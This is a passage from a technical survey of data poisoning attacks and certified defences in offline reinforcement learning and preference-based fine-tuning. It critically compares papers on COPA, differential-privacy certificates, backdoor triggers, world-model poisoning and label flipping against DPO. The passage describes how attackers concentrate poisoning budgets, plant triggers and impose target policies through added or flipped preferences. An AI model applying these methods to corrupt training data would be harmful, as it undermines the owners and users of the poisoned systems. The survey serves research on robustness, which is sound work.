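*Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) avoids the tree search by making the training random. Its certificates come from differential privacy. A random procedure is differentially private if altering one record can change the probability of any result by only a small factor plus a small constant. Researchers devised this guarantee to protect the people whose data a model learns from, but it also limits how much a poisoner can shift those probabilities by altering records.

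Formally, for any set G of policies that training might produce,

Pr(policy in G, poisoned data) ≤ e^η · Pr(policy in G, clean data) + δ,

where η, which the privacy literature calls ε, grows with the number of alterations. To achieve this, the training algorithm limits the influence of each sampled tuple on an update and adds random noise in proportion to that limit. A second version limits the influence of each whole episode instead.

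If no result becomes much more or less likely, the expected return J cannot change much either. For returns between 0 and b, Liu and colleagues prove that

J(poisoned) ≥ e^(−η) · (J(clean) − bδ).

Suppose δ is zero and one false episode changes any probability by a factor of at most 1.01. Then 70 false episodes change it by a factor of at most 1.01⁷⁰, or about 2, so the expected return cannot fall below about half its clean value. This argument also works in random environments and with continuous actions, such as the forces on a robot's joints.

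The size of the certificate depends heavily on how one adds up the privacy loss over training updates. Liu and colleagues mainly use Rényi differential privacy, which tracks this total more tightly. In Freeway, with a noise level of 2, Rényi differential privacy gives DQN a mean certificate of 58.7 episodes per action, compared with 0.7 under the definition above.

For action certificates, Liu and colleagues train 50 policies with independent noise and estimate the probability that training produces a policy that chooses each action. If all 50 go forward, the probability of going forward is at least about 0.85 and that of any other action is at most about 0.15, at the confidence level they use. Each false episode can lower the first probability and raise the second by at most the same factor. If that factor is 1.01, going forward remains the most likely choice with up to 87 false episodes.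 Each policy can learn from the whole dataset, and the certified number of false episodes can exceed half the number of policies.

The certified return is an average over both the noise in training and the episodes, so a single trained policy could have a lower expected return than the certified value.

### Checking the comparison with COPA

Liu and colleagues tested their method on three tasks, with two million tuples for each. For Freeway and Breakout, they reran COPA with 50 parts and chose noise levels that gave a similar return. The table shows their results for DQN, with certificates measured in episodes.

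| | Return without attack | Mean certificate per action | Largest certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, no defence | 20.1 | None | None |
| Freeway, noise level 2 | 16.6 | 58.7 | 66 |
| Freeway, COPA | 16.4 | 10.1 | 13 |
| Breakout, no defence | 385.4 | None | None |
| Breakout, noise level 1.5 | 320.8 | 7.6 | 99 |
| Breakout, COPA | 325.7 | 6.6 | 25 |

More noise gives larger certificates and lower returns. Raising the noise level from 1.5 to 2 in Breakout increases the mean certificate to 16.9 episodes but reduces the return to 268.4. For C51, another learning algorithm, a noise level of 2 reduces the return from 389.3 to 102.7. In the third task, HalfCheetah, which simulates a running robot, the same level reduces the return only from 96.5 to 87.0.

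According to the paper's abstract, its certificates are five times as large as COPA's. That holds for the largest certificate in Freeway, but in Breakout the largest is four times COPA's and the mean is only about 15 per cent higher. The Freeway ratio also depends on the rerun of COPA. Wu and colleagues' original Freeway results, on a different dataset, imply a largest certificate of about 25, and the paper's 66 is less than three times that.

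The abstract also claims that the return falls by no more than half with up to 7 per cent of the data poisoned, compared with 0.008 per cent for COPA. These percentages appear to refer to datasets of very different sizes, so their ratio of almost 900 overstates the advantage in numbers of episodes. For Freeway, the dataset of Liu and colleagues has 976 episodes, of which 7.17 per cent is 70, while that of Wu and colleagues has 121,892, of which 0.008 per cent is about 10. The advantage in episodes is therefore about seven times, or fourteen times if the attacker replaces episodes, because COPA counts each replacement twice. For Breakout, the same calculation gives about 75 episodes, compared with 16 for COPA.

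Comparing the methods by the percentage of data poisoned puts COPA at a disadvantage, because the maximum poisoning it can certify depends on the number of parts the dataset is split into, not on the dataset's size. COPA's guarantee also applies to a shortened episode, while the newer method's applies to the expected return over full episodes. The newer method is probably stronger as well as more general, but by much less than the abstract suggests.

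The 7 per cent figure is also a share of episodes, so an attacker can exceed it by altering one tuple in each of the 976 episodes, or 0.05 per cent of the data. The version of the certificate that protects against altered tuples does not cover this attack either. For the same certified return, the number of tuples it tolerates is roughly ten times the number of episodes the other version tolerates, which is about 700 tuples here. Liu and colleagues leave for future work a training method that provides both kinds of certificate.

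### Ruling out a particular change

An attacker with a target policy π† needs a specific change, which can be harder to force than any change at all. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) applies partition and voting to language models and certifies that an attacker cannot cause a particular harmful change in the output. COPA's sets of possible actions give similar information about a single state. In the example, an attacker needs 14 alterations to make the agent wait but 17 to make it go back.

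Generating text raises the same difficulty as controlling an agent, because each word affects the ones that follow. The 2026 paper reports such certificates for AI agents' calls to software tools when 0.5 per cent of the training data is poisoned. With a poisoning budget of nine, it reports a certification rate above 90 per cent over more than 20 tokens (words or parts of words).

### When an attack exceeds the certificate

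An attack larger than an action certificate covers may still fail. To change the vote in the 50-part example, an attacker with 14 false episodes would have to get each one into a different part whose policy votes to go forward, and each would have to outweigh all the genuine episodes in its part. Voting can therefore help even when it provides no certificate. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, voting reduced the success rate of backdoor attacks from 40–48 per cent to below 6 per cent.

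Return certificates weaken gradually as the attack grows. For HalfCheetah with a noise level of 2, Liu and colleagues certify an expected return of 48.8 when 10 per cent of the episodes are poisoned and 23.2 when 20 per cent are. In their tests with 20 per cent poisoned, the return was 75.9 when the attacker replaced the rewards with random numbers and 61.0 when it reversed their signs. Both returns are above the certified 23.2, perhaps partly because the attacks were simple and not tuned against the defence.

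To know whether a certificate covers an attack, the data owner needs an independent limit on the attacker's budget. Many realistic budgets are too large for COPA to certify. Zhou and colleagues' attack on sequence coverage poisoned 1 per cent of the data. In Wu and colleagues' Freeway dataset, 1 per cent is about 1,200 episodes, almost 50 times the maximum that COPA can certify with 50 parts. Wu and colleagues also warn that their guarantee does not hold if the attacker can modify the training algorithm.

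An action certificate can be useful even if the data are already poisoned. It covers every dataset within k alterations of the one the owner has, including the clean original if the attacker made at most k alterations. A vote of 36 to 10 then shows that the clean data would have led to the same action. The owner can check the vote in any state the agent reaches, including one that contains a backdoor trigger. A certified return does not protect against triggers, because it describes how the policy performs in an environment without them.

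## Attacks and defences with neural networks

A certificate holds against every attack within its budget, whereas an experiment measures what one attack does to one learning algorithm. If the attack succeeds, an attacker needs no more than that budget against that algorithm, though another algorithm might withstand the attack. If it fails, a better attack with the same budget might still succeed.

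Most of these experiments use D4RL, a public collection of datasets from simulated robots such as Walker2d, Hopper and HalfCheetah. A "medium" dataset comes from a mediocre policy, a "medium-expert" one adds data from an expert, and a "medium-replay" one contains the data the mediocre policy learned from. Some papers report raw returns, often in the thousands, while others rescale them so that a random policy scores about 0 and an expert about 100.

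Attacks usually target three pessimistic algorithms, none of which has a defence against false data. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) lowers the estimated values of actions missing from the data, implicit Q-learning (IQL) never evaluates such actions, and batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ) considers only actions that resemble recorded ones.

### False rewards for an unknown learner

*Universal Black-Box Reward Poisoning Attack Against Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gumaste and Singh, 2024) studies an attacker who has the whole dataset but does not know which algorithm the victim will use. The attacker may change each reward by at most twice the largest absolute reward in the data. The total change may not exceed the amount needed to reverse the sign of 30 per cent of the rewards.

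The attack exploits the fact that any pessimistic learner picks roughly the best policy that the data cover. The attacker finds good and bad policies among those covered, then falsifies rewards so that the bad ones look good and the good ones look bad. The table gives rescaled scores, averaged over five runs. The TD3+BC algorithm combines value learning with copying recorded actions.

| Dataset and victim | Clean data | Attack | 30% of signs reversed at random | All signs reversed |
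|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah medium-expert, TD3+BC | 91.0 | 76.2 | 89.8 | 13.1 |
| Hopper medium-expert, TD3+BC | 105.9 | 82.1 | 99.8 | 16.9 |
| HalfCheetah medium-replay, IQL | 44.3 | 37.8 | 43.5 | 1.1 |
| Walker2d medium, CQL | 81.8 | 73.1 | 77.4 | 67.7 |
| Walker2d medium-replay, IQL | 80.2 | 31.9 | 78.7 | −0.2 |
| Hopper medium-replay, CQL | 85.2 | 30.3 | 25.1 | 0.7 |

The attack reduces the sum of the scores by 32 per cent, compared with 15 per cent for random reversal. Random reversal is weak because it turns an average reward of r into 0.7r − 0.3r = 0.4r. Every policy's expected return shrinks by the same factor, so the best policy stays the best and only the added noise can mislead the learner. According to Xu and colleagues, earlier papers on robust offline learning, including the one by Ye and colleagues on general function approximation, tested their algorithms against random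 reversal, which makes those tests undemanding.

The new attack is not always the strongest. With the same budget, an attack adapted from online learning reduced IQL's score on HalfCheetah to 1.7, while the new attack reduced it only to 37.8. Testing only the new attack would have made IQL seem fairly robust on this dataset.

On the Walker2d medium dataset, CQL still scores 67.7 when every reward has the wrong sign. The data consist almost entirely of one mediocre policy's behaviour, and a pessimistic learner like CQL stays close to that behaviour whatever the rewards are.

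### Choosing which records to alter

Later attacks try to concentrate the budget on the records that influence the learner most. They often identify these records by temporal-difference error, the gap between a tuple's target (its reward plus the discounted estimated value of the next state) and the current estimate of its action-value. *Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* makes the size of each alteration proportional to this error.

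The proportional rule follows from how the paper measures the budget. The attacker maximises the sum of each alteration's size times the tuple's error, subject to a limit on the sum of squared sizes. Suppose two tuples have errors of 3 and 1, and the limit is 1. Altering both by 0.71 gives a total of 2.83, and altering only the first gives 3. Alterations of 0.95 and 0.32, which are in the ratio 3 to 1, give the maximum of 3.16. If the budget limited the sum of absolute sizes instead, the attacker would do best to alter only the first tuple.

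On Walker2d, the attack reduced the return of CQL from 3,718 to 681. Random noise reduced it to 3,152, while deliberately harmful changes to random tuples reduced it to 2,129 and equal-sized changes to high-error tuples reduced it to 929. Most of the extra damage compared with random noise therefore comes from the direction of the changes and the choice of tuples. Proportional allocation adds a little more, and it beat equal-sized changes in 27 of 28 settings. IQL was much more robust, losing at most 33 per cent of its return, whereas CQL, BCQ and a fourth algorithm, BEAR, lost up to 82–85 per cent.

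The paper labels its budgets with pairs of numbers, from (0.01, 0.5) to (0.1, 0.05), but does not define them. They are probably the share of tuples altered and the size of each alteration. If so, the sum of absolute changes is the same in every setting, yet CQL's return after the attack ranges from 681 to 2,693. The sum of squared changes is ten times larger in the first setting than in the last, so this range does not show that an attacker with a fixed L2 budget does better by making larger changes to fewer tuples. The abstract claims that the attack evades statistical and spectral defences, but the paper reports no detection tests.

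### A backdoor with 5 per cent of the data

*CS-GBA* (Zhao, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to backdoors. The attacker rewrites the 5 per cent of tuples with the largest temporal-difference errors, so that a trigger in the state appears to make a harmful action rewarding. The trigger is a sensor reading that is legal but unusual in combination with the other readings. The table compares the return of CQL on the medium datasets under this attack and under BAFFLE, an earlier attack that poisons 10 per cent of the data at random.

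| | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trigger | 3,430 | 4,726 | 1,941 |
| Trigger every 50 steps | 3,176 | 4,266 | 1,930 |
| Trigger every 20 steps | 3,166 | 3,669 | 1,377 |
| Trigger every 10 steps | 452 | 2,873 | 33 |
| Trigger every 10 steps, 5% of tuples chosen at random | 2,972 | 3,310 | 1,031 |
| BAFFLE, no trigger | 3,402 | 4,695 | 951 |
| BAFFLE, trigger every 10 steps | 1,336 | 2,944 | 29 |

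The choice of tuples matters a great deal on Walker2d and Hopper but much less on HalfCheetah. The frequency of the trigger also matters. On Walker2d, a trigger every 20 steps reduces the agent's return by 8 per cent and one every 10 steps reduces it by 87 per cent, perhaps because the robot recovers from occasional bad actions but falls over when they come too often. The 5 per cent budget therefore understates what the attacker needs, since the attacker must also falsify one sensor reading in ten while the robot is running.

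A larger budget can make a backdoor easier to detect. When Zhao and colleagues poisoned 10 per cent of the tuples, CQL's return on Hopper fell to 937 even without the trigger, a drop the owner might notice. At 5 per cent, the agent performed almost normally until the trigger appeared, so neither a guarantee of low suboptimality nor a certified return would rule out the backdoor.

### Attacks without access to rewards

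Records of human driving often lack the rewards an attacker would use to find the important actions. In *Reward-Free Action Poisoning in Offline RL via Conditional Shapley Value Estimation*, He, Yu and colleagues (2026) train a scoring function to tell expert actions from others and use the scores in place of rewards. They then rank the steps of an episode by their Shapley value, a measure from cooperative game theory. A step's Shapley value is a weighted average, over every subset of the other steps, of how much knowing that step raises the expected total score. The attacker replaces the actions at the highest-ranked steps.

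Across six combinations of robot and victim on medium-expert data, the attack reduced the average score from 100 to 24. Altering actions at random steps reduced it to 41, and an attack that uses rewards reduced it to 25. The result shows that the attacker can manage without rewards, although it needs a small expert dataset instead. It doesn't show that Shapley values are better than rewards, because the difference between 24 and 25 is well within the variation between runs.

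He and colleagues do not state what share of the actions they altered, so their experiment gives no upper limit on the budget an attacker needs. The share may have been large, since random alterations alone lowered the victims' scores by more than half.

One of the models attacked was the Decision Transformer, which treats control as sequence prediction, predicting the next action from recent states, recent actions and the total reward still to be earned. Dai, Ma and colleagues (2025) found in *TrojanTO* that falsifying the rewards attached to a planted action had almost no effect on a backdoor in such models, because they are trained to reproduce recorded actions rather than to maximise reward. They are still vulnerable to false actions. The attack by He and colleagues reduced the Decision Transformer's score on Walker2d from 107.7 to 27.6. The attack by Dai and colleagues modifies the weights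 of a trained model, so its budget of 0.3 per cent of trajectories is not comparable with the budgets for poisoning data.

### Poisoning a learned world model

Some agents learn a world model, a network that predicts the next state, and choose actions by simulating their consequences. *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (Hu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) attacks such a model when its owner updates it with new data. The victim, TD-MPC2, had trained on a million clean tuples before the update, which added 5,000 more. The attacker could alter the next state in 500 of the new tuples, or 10 per cent of the new data and 0.05 per cent of all the training data.

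The attacker first looks for a world model that is close to the true one but leads the planner to act badly. It then alters the data so that ordinary training moves the victim towards this harmful model. In the main experiments, the attacker knows the victim's weights and training method. The table compares the attack with random alterations and with an attacker that can install the harmful model directly.

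| Task | Clean data | Random alterations | Attack | Harmful model installed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog-run | 637 | 607 | 478 | 270 |
| Humanoid-walk | 868 | 826 | 775 | 307 |
| Cheetah-run | 838 | 830 | 806 | 389 |
| Push (robot arm) | 1,784 | 1,476 | 1,641 | 1,464 |

Across the twelve tasks, the loss ranged from 4 per cent on cheetah-run to 25 per cent on dog-run, with a median of about 11 per cent. Random alterations did more damage than the attack on two tasks, including push. These results come from settings that favour stealth, and Hu and colleagues report larger losses when the attacker cares less about detection. The attack became weaker when they kept the number of false tuples fixed and added more clean ones.

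A detector that accumulates prediction errors along a trajectory could hardly distinguish the poisoned data from clean data on push. It scored 0.51, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When the attacker made larger, less careful alterations, the score rose to 0.86. A second defence, which discards the 20 per cent of tuples that fit worst, made the attack on humanoid-walk more damaging. Hu and colleagues suspect that it discarded clean tuples and kept false ones.

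### Comparing the budgets with the theory

With 20 features, the offline lower bound of Zhang and colleagues reaches order H at an ε of 5 per cent. If the 256 units in the last hidden layer of a typical network count as features, it reaches order H at about 0.4 per cent. Severe losses at budgets of 1 to 10 per cent are therefore compatible with the theory, but the theory does not predict them, because the bound describes the worst environment in a class rather than Walker2d in particular. The bound also assumes fixed features, whereas a network learns its features from the poisoned data.

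The upper bounds do not help either. Reversing a reward changes it by twice its size, so the total budget of Xu and colleagues is 0.6 times the sum of all absolute rewards. Suppose the rewards are positive and the recorded episodes earn half of the maximum return on average. Ye and colleagues scale the maximum return to 1, so the total corruption per episode, ζ/n, is 0.3. With only four features, their rate dζ/n is already 1.2, more than the maximum return. Their algorithm also relies on good coverage, which records from one or two policies are unlikely to provide, and CQL and the other victims lack its weights and penalties.

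The model-based guarantee of Ye and colleagues does not cover the attack on world models. The guarantee excludes next states that were impossible before the attack, and in a deterministic simulator that includes every false next state.

In both the theory and the experiments, concentrating the budget helps the attacker. In the proof of the lower bound, the adversary uses its whole budget on the rarest state-action pair. In the backdoor experiment on Walker2d, choosing the tuples well reduced the return under the trigger from 2,972 to 452 with no increase in ε. For CQL on Walker2d, the smallest clearly stated budget that ruins the agent is 1 per cent of the data, in Zhou and colleagues' attack on sequence coverage. This figure does not measure how much poisoning the best possible learner could withstand.

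### Weighting data by resemblance to a trusted set

*Density-Ratio Weighted Behavioral Cloning* (Pandian and Baheri, 2025) assumes that the owner has a small set of trajectories known to be clean. A classifier learns to distinguish this set from the main dataset. Its output is used to weight each trajectory in the main dataset by an estimate of how much more common such a trajectory is in clean data than in the main dataset. The agent then learns to copy the recorded actions, and trajectories with larger weights count more in training.

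The experiments used four simulated robots and corrupted 20 to 100 per cent of trajectories by adding noise to states or actions, shuffling next states or reversing positive rewards. With up to 60 per cent of trajectories corrupted, the weighted method kept over 80 per cent of its clean return. Ordinary cloning lost about 0.8 percentage points of its clean return for each percentage point of corruption, so it kept about 52 per cent at 60 per cent corruption. BCQ and BRAC, another offline algorithm, fell below half of their clean return when between 40 and 60 per cent of trajectories were corrupted.

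The reference set contains 20 per cent of the expert trajectories. Trusted records like these can let a defence avoid the lower bounds, but an owner with that many clean expert trajectories could also train on them alone, and the paper does not test this. On HalfCheetah with noisy actions, the weighted method still scored over 10,000 when every trajectory was corrupted, compared with about 2,500 for ordinary cloning. This is hard to explain, because the main dataset had no clean trajectories left to receive large weights, and the paper states that the policy does not train on the reference set.

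The paper proves an error bound that does not depend on the contaminated share α, but only if the cap on the weights is at least 1/(1 − α). The experiments use a cap of 2, which meets this condition only when α is at most 50 per cent. At 60 per cent, a clean trajectory's correct weight can be 2.5. Capping it at 2 may do little harm in practice, because reducing all the clean weights by the same factor does not change which policy fits the clean data best.

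A more serious condition is that the classifier must be accurate. With a cap of 2, the bound multiplies the classifier's average error by 9, so an error of 0.05 allows the estimated loss to be wrong by 45 per cent of its maximum. The experiments use corruptions that are fixed in advance and not adapted to the defence. An attacker who knew what the reference trajectories looked like could design false ones to resemble them, but Pandian and Baheri do not test this.

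### Learners built for corrupted data

Other defences need no reference set. Many build on IQL, which was the most robust to the budget-allocation attack on Walker2d. RIQL adapts IQL to corrupted data, and RDT does the same for the Decision Transformer. *ADG* (2025) instead tries to restore the dataset before training with a diffusion model, a type of network that learns to remove noise. Its main tests use datasets with 30 per cent of the data corrupted, both at random and adversarially. They include datasets cut to 10 per cent or 1 per cent of their size, because earlier work had found that corruption does more damage when data are scarce.

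In the worst case, no learner with four or more features could tolerate 30 per cent corruption. A method that performs well at this level has therefore been tested on corruptions much milder than the worst case.

*Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Xu and Chen, 2025) reports that even robust algorithms fail when the corruption affects observations or several parts of the data at once. The proposed explanation is that corrupted data lead training to sharp minima, where a small change in the network's weights greatly increases the error. Xu and Chen therefore add an optimiser that seeks flatter minima, and report that it improves both IQL and RIQL under random and adversarial corruption.

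*Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption* (2025) extends the tests to agents that continue learning online after training on stored data. Its main experiments corrupt 30 per cent of the offline data and 50 per cent of the online data. The offline corruption is random noise, so these experiments do not test an adversary who chooses which tuples to falsify.

The newest comparison, *Drift Q-Learning* (2026), also uses random changes. It replaces 20, 30 or 40 per cent of the recorded agent's actions with random ones in two tasks, moving a cube with a robot arm and steering a four-legged robot through a maze. The paper's new method had the highest success rate on the cube task at every level. In the maze, an earlier method, ReBRAC, did better at 20 and 30 per cent, and the new method did better at 40. The paper describes the replacement as a change to how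 the data are collected. If the robots carried out the random actions, every tuple is a true record, and the experiment measures tolerance of erratic behaviour rather than of false data.

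## Corrupted human preference data

For many tasks nobody can write down a reward, but people can say which of two attempts they prefer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) learns from these preferences instead of recorded rewards, most prominently in fine-tuning large language models. An adversary can falsify preferences just as it can falsify rewards. But with preferences, the learner has to infer the rewards through a statistical model of human choice, and this step can turn a small corruption into a large error.

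### What a flipped label does

Each record holds two trajectories, τ₀ and τ₁, and a label o, which is +1 if the person preferred τ₁ and −1 if they preferred τ₀. The standard logistic model, which Bradley and Terry proposed in 1952, assumes that

P(o = +1) = σ(r(τ₁) − r(τ₀)), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)),

where r(τ) is the total reward of a trajectory. In the two-place example, staying in the east for both steps earns 2.0 and staying in the west earns 1.0. The difference is 1.0, so about 73 per cent of people prefer the first trajectory.

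Some learners fit a reward model, the reward function that makes the labels most probable, and then look for a policy that earns a high reward under it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and fits the policy directly to the labels.

Suppose 100 people compare the two trajectories and 73 prefer the east. The estimated reward difference is ln(73/27) = 0.99. Flipping one label lowers it to ln(72/28) = 0.94, flipping 23 lowers it to zero, and one more reverses its sign. If only one person had compared the pair, a single flip would have reversed the sign.

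Flipping a label shifts the estimate more when people nearly agree. If 99 of 100 people prefer one trajectory, the estimate is 4.60, and one flip lowers it to 3.89, a shift 14 times as large as before. In general, flipping a small fraction q of a pair's labels shifts the estimate by about q/(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of people who prefer the better trajectory. For a reward difference Δ, 1/(p(1 − p)) equals 2 + e^Δ + e^(−Δ), which grows exponentially with Δ.

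### Guarantees for a corrupted fraction

*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2024) lets the adversary inspect N comparisons and alter both the trajectories and the labels in any εN of them. A comparison of two ten-step episodes contains 20 tuples, so this ε is closer to a fraction of episodes than to a fraction of tuples.

Their method fits rewards that are linear in known features. After a preliminary filter removes outlying trajectories, the method discards the fraction ε of comparisons that are least probable under the current fit, refits, and repeats until the fit barely improves. A robust offline algorithm, such as the one by Zhang and colleagues, then uses the estimated rewards. Trimming requires ε as an input even under uniform coverage, where the offline algorithm can work without it.

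The data must still cover states and actions so that the learner can plan, but they must now also cover the differences between the two trajectories in a pair. If both trajectories in every pair spent the same number of steps staying in the east, the learner could infer nothing from the comparisons about the reward for staying there, however often the data included that action.

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026), in *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*, extend the analysis to n agents, each with its own preferences. They measure failure by the Nash gap, the sum of what each agent could gain by changing its policy while the others keep theirs. The data must cover both an equilibrium and deviations from it by a single agent, because the learner must know what would happen if one agent deviated. They call this unilateral coverage.

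| | Coverage | Corruption term, up to constants and logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Mandal and colleagues | Uniform | (H³ + √(Hd) · e^(2L)) · ε^(1−o(1))/ξ |
| Mandal and colleagues | Relative condition number κ | H²dK√(κε) + H^(5/4)d^(3/4)(κε)^(1/4) |
| Mandal and colleagues | Generalised coverage ratio ν | νKH²d^(3/2)√ε |
| Nika and colleagues, multi-agent | Uniform | Hn(e^H/ξ_R + H√d/ξ_P) · ε^(1−o(1)) |
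| Nika and colleagues, multi-agent | Unilateral | (1/√C_R + 1/√C_P) · H^(5/2)nd^(3/4)√ε |

The coefficients ξ, ξ_R, ξ_P, C_R and C_P are larger when coverage is better. ε^(1−o(1)) means ε multiplied by about exp(√ln(1/ε)), a factor of 8.6 when ε is 1 per cent. This factor grows more slowly than any positive power of 1/ε, so the dependence on ε is nearly linear.

### The exponential factor

The factors e^(2L) and e^H are far more serious, and the summary tables of both papers leave them out. They come from the flat ends of the logistic curve. When one trajectory is much better than the other, almost everyone prefers it, and making it even better hardly changes the labels. The likelihood therefore falls slowly as the estimated reward moves away from the truth, so false labels can move the estimate a long way even if they change the likelihood only slightly.

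The proof divides the strength of this pull, which is roughly proportional to ε, by the smallest curvature of the likelihood. L is a bound on the length of a trajectory's feature vector. When reward differences are also at most L, the curvature of one comparison is at least about e^(−L), and Mandal and colleagues use the looser value e^(−2L). They list each step's features separately, which keeps the length below √H. The multi-agent paper adds the features up, so the length can reach H and its reward-estimation lemma contains e^H, which is about 22,000 for ten steps and 485 million for twenty. The exponent could be larger still, because the bound on reward differences assumes a weight vector of length at most 1, but the algorithm searches over vectors as long as √(Hd).

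The effect is real, not just a weakness of the proof. Suppose 1,000 people compare two trajectories. If the rewards differ by 5, about seven people choose the worse trajectory, and if they differ by 10, almost nobody does. An adversary can therefore make a difference of 10 look like 5 by flipping seven labels. If the two rewards were equal, seven flips would shift the estimated difference by only about 0.03.

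Such an error matters when a policy has to weigh risks. Suppose a risky action leads to the better trajectory with probability 0.6 and to the worse one otherwise, while a safe action earns 4 more than the worse one. The risky action is worth 6, but after the attack it appears to be worth 3, so the learner plays safe and loses 2 per episode. (This assumes that nobody directly compared the safe outcome with the better trajectory, which would expose the error.)

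Under partial coverage, the same factor enters the bound through K, the maximum slope of the inverse of σ over the possible preference probabilities. At probability p, this slope is 1/(p(1 − p)), so K also grows exponentially with the range of reward differences. The multi-agent bound for unilateral coverage, as stated, contains no such factor.

### Partial coverage and the remaining gap

When coverage is partial, many reward functions may explain the labels about equally well. Mandal and colleagues keep all of them and look for a policy that performs well under the worst of them, a form of pessimism. Because comparisons reveal only differences in reward, they measure each policy's value relative to a reference policy's.

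To find the least favourable reward function, the learner must know how the best achievable value changes with the reward weights. The method's first version estimates this change from many approximate values, which worsens the error rate to ε^(1/4). It also requires on the order of H^(3/2)d⁵/ε³ runs of the offline algorithm, or about three trillion for ten steps, ten features and an ε of 1 per cent. The second version uses an offline algorithm that also returns the average features its policy encounters. For linear rewards, these averages give the change directly, which restores the √ε rate, but the data must also satisfy a different coverage condition, based on the generalised coverage ratio.

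The multi-agent method approximates the corresponding rate of change by the difference in average features between the two policies that generated the data. It then searches all joint policies for the one with the smallest Nash gap, which is computationally intractable. Nika and colleagues keep the √ε rate in quasi-polynomial time by seeking a coarse correlated equilibrium instead of a Nash equilibrium, which lets the agents coordinate their actions through a shared random signal.

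Under uniform coverage, the upper and lower bounds nearly agree in their dependence on ε. The argument with two environments that produce the same data also works for preferences. Suppose 200 of 10,000 comparisons are between trajectories A and B, and ε is 0.2 per cent, so the adversary can flip 20 labels. If A is better by 0.2, about 110 of the 200 labels favour it. The adversary can reduce this to about 90, the number expected from honest labels if B were better by 0.2. A learner that chooses either trajectory therefore loses 0.2 in one of the two cases, and this loss is proportional to ε for small ε. Neither paper proves a lower bound that matches its upper bound's dependence on H or d, or the exponential factor. For weaker coverage, the multi-agent paper leaves open whether √ε is necessary.

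### Adding comparisons to impose a policy

An attacker may instead add comparisons without changing the honest ones. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) studies how many comparisons an attacker must add to impose a target policy π†. In this setting, the attacker knows the environment, the honest data and the learner, and can produce a pair of trajectories with any desired difference in features.

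Without honest data, the attacker only has to overcome the learner's regularisation, a penalty of (λ/2)‖ω‖² on the reward weights ω. To make the learner fit the weights ω†, the attacker can add identical comparisons whose feature difference points in the direction of ω†. If ω† gives a pair a reward difference of x, each comparison counteracts the penalty by an amount proportional to x/(1 + e^x), which is largest, at about 0.278, when x is 1.28. Comparisons have less effect when x is smaller, and also when it is larger, because the fitted model already predicts their labels. The attack therefore needs about λ‖ω†‖²/0.278 comparisons, or 90 if λ is 1 and ω† has length 5.

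If the learner only maximises the estimated reward, only the direction of ω† matters, so the attacker can shorten it until one comparison is enough. Many systems also penalise the policy, with strength β, for moving away from a reference policy, and then the size of the rewards matters too. Suppose the reference policy gives one response with probability 0.1 and the alternative with probability 0.9, and the attacker wants to swap these probabilities. The reward difference between the two responses must be 0.44 if β is 0.1 and 4.4 if β is 1.

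Honest data raise the cost. If 730 of 1,000 people prefer response A to response B, the attacker needs more than 460 extra votes for B to reverse the estimate. It could manage with five comparisons if they differed a hundred times as much in their features, so the number of comparisons is an incomplete measure of the budget. In one-step problems, where feature differences cannot exceed 2, Nika and colleagues show that for n honest comparisons and a learner with a reference policy,

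(λ‖ω†‖² + 2n‖ω†‖)/0.278

additions are enough. With 1,000 honest comparisons, λ = 1 and an ω† of length 1, this is about 7,200.

For learners without a reference policy, their bound becomes small if π† needs to be optimal by only a small margin, but the theorem then requires trajectories long enough to have very large feature differences. Its construction also appears to be incomplete when there are several features, because the added comparisons all point along ω†, while the honest data generally pull the fit in another direction too. Comparisons that directly oppose the honest data's pull would avoid this problem.

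### Whether direct methods are harder to poison

For DPO, Nika and colleagues consider policies that choose each response with probability proportional to exp(ψ · θ), where ψ is a known feature vector and θ the policy's parameters. Without honest data, the number of comparisons needed is

2⌈(λ/0.557) · (D − ρ)²⌉,

where D is the distance between the parameters of the target and reference policies, and ρ is how close to the target the learner must get. The upper and lower bounds both have this form, but the proofs use different values of ρ. With λ = 1, D = 5 and a ρ of 0.1 for the upper bound and 1 for the lower, they are 88 and 58. With n honest comparisons, the lower bound falls by n, so in this example it says nothing once there are 58 of them. The upper bound grows in proportion to n.

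Nika and colleagues conclude that DPO becomes less susceptible than reward-model learning as the target moves further from the reference policy. Their ratio compares a lower bound for DPO with an upper bound for the reward-model learner, and the upper bound also grows with the distance. If both methods use the same features, the reward weights needed are β times the change in policy parameters. DPO then solves the same logistic regression, but with a penalty 1/β² times as strong. Without honest data, poisoning DPO takes 1/β² times as many comparisons as poisoning the reward-model learner, or 100 times as many when β is 0.1, whatever the distance. With enough honest data to make the penalty unimportant, the two methods should be about equally easy to poison.

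### Flipping labels in a fixed dataset

*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) studies an attacker who can only flip existing labels. For the same class of DPO learners, flipping a label changes the gradient of the training loss by β times the difference between the two responses' features, up to sign. This change doesn't depend on the current policy because σ(x) and σ(−x) add up to 1.

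To make the learner adopt the target policy exactly, the flips must cancel g†, the gradient of the clean loss at that policy. Finding the smallest set of flips that does this is computationally hard in general. Since features have length at most 1, each flip changes the gradient by at most 2β, so the attacker needs at least ‖g†‖/(2β) flips. In the example with 730 votes for A, 230 flips make the vote even. This is half the 460 additions needed, because each flip removes one vote and adds another. The general lower bound is 115 flips, since it allows for pairs whose features differ by twice as much as in this example.

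Some targets are out of reach however many labels the attacker flips. If the responses in every pair were equally polite, no set of flips could teach the learner to be rude. Yang and colleagues also give conditions under which no attack with K flips can reach the target. One of them is

‖g†‖² > B²(K + mK(K − 1)),

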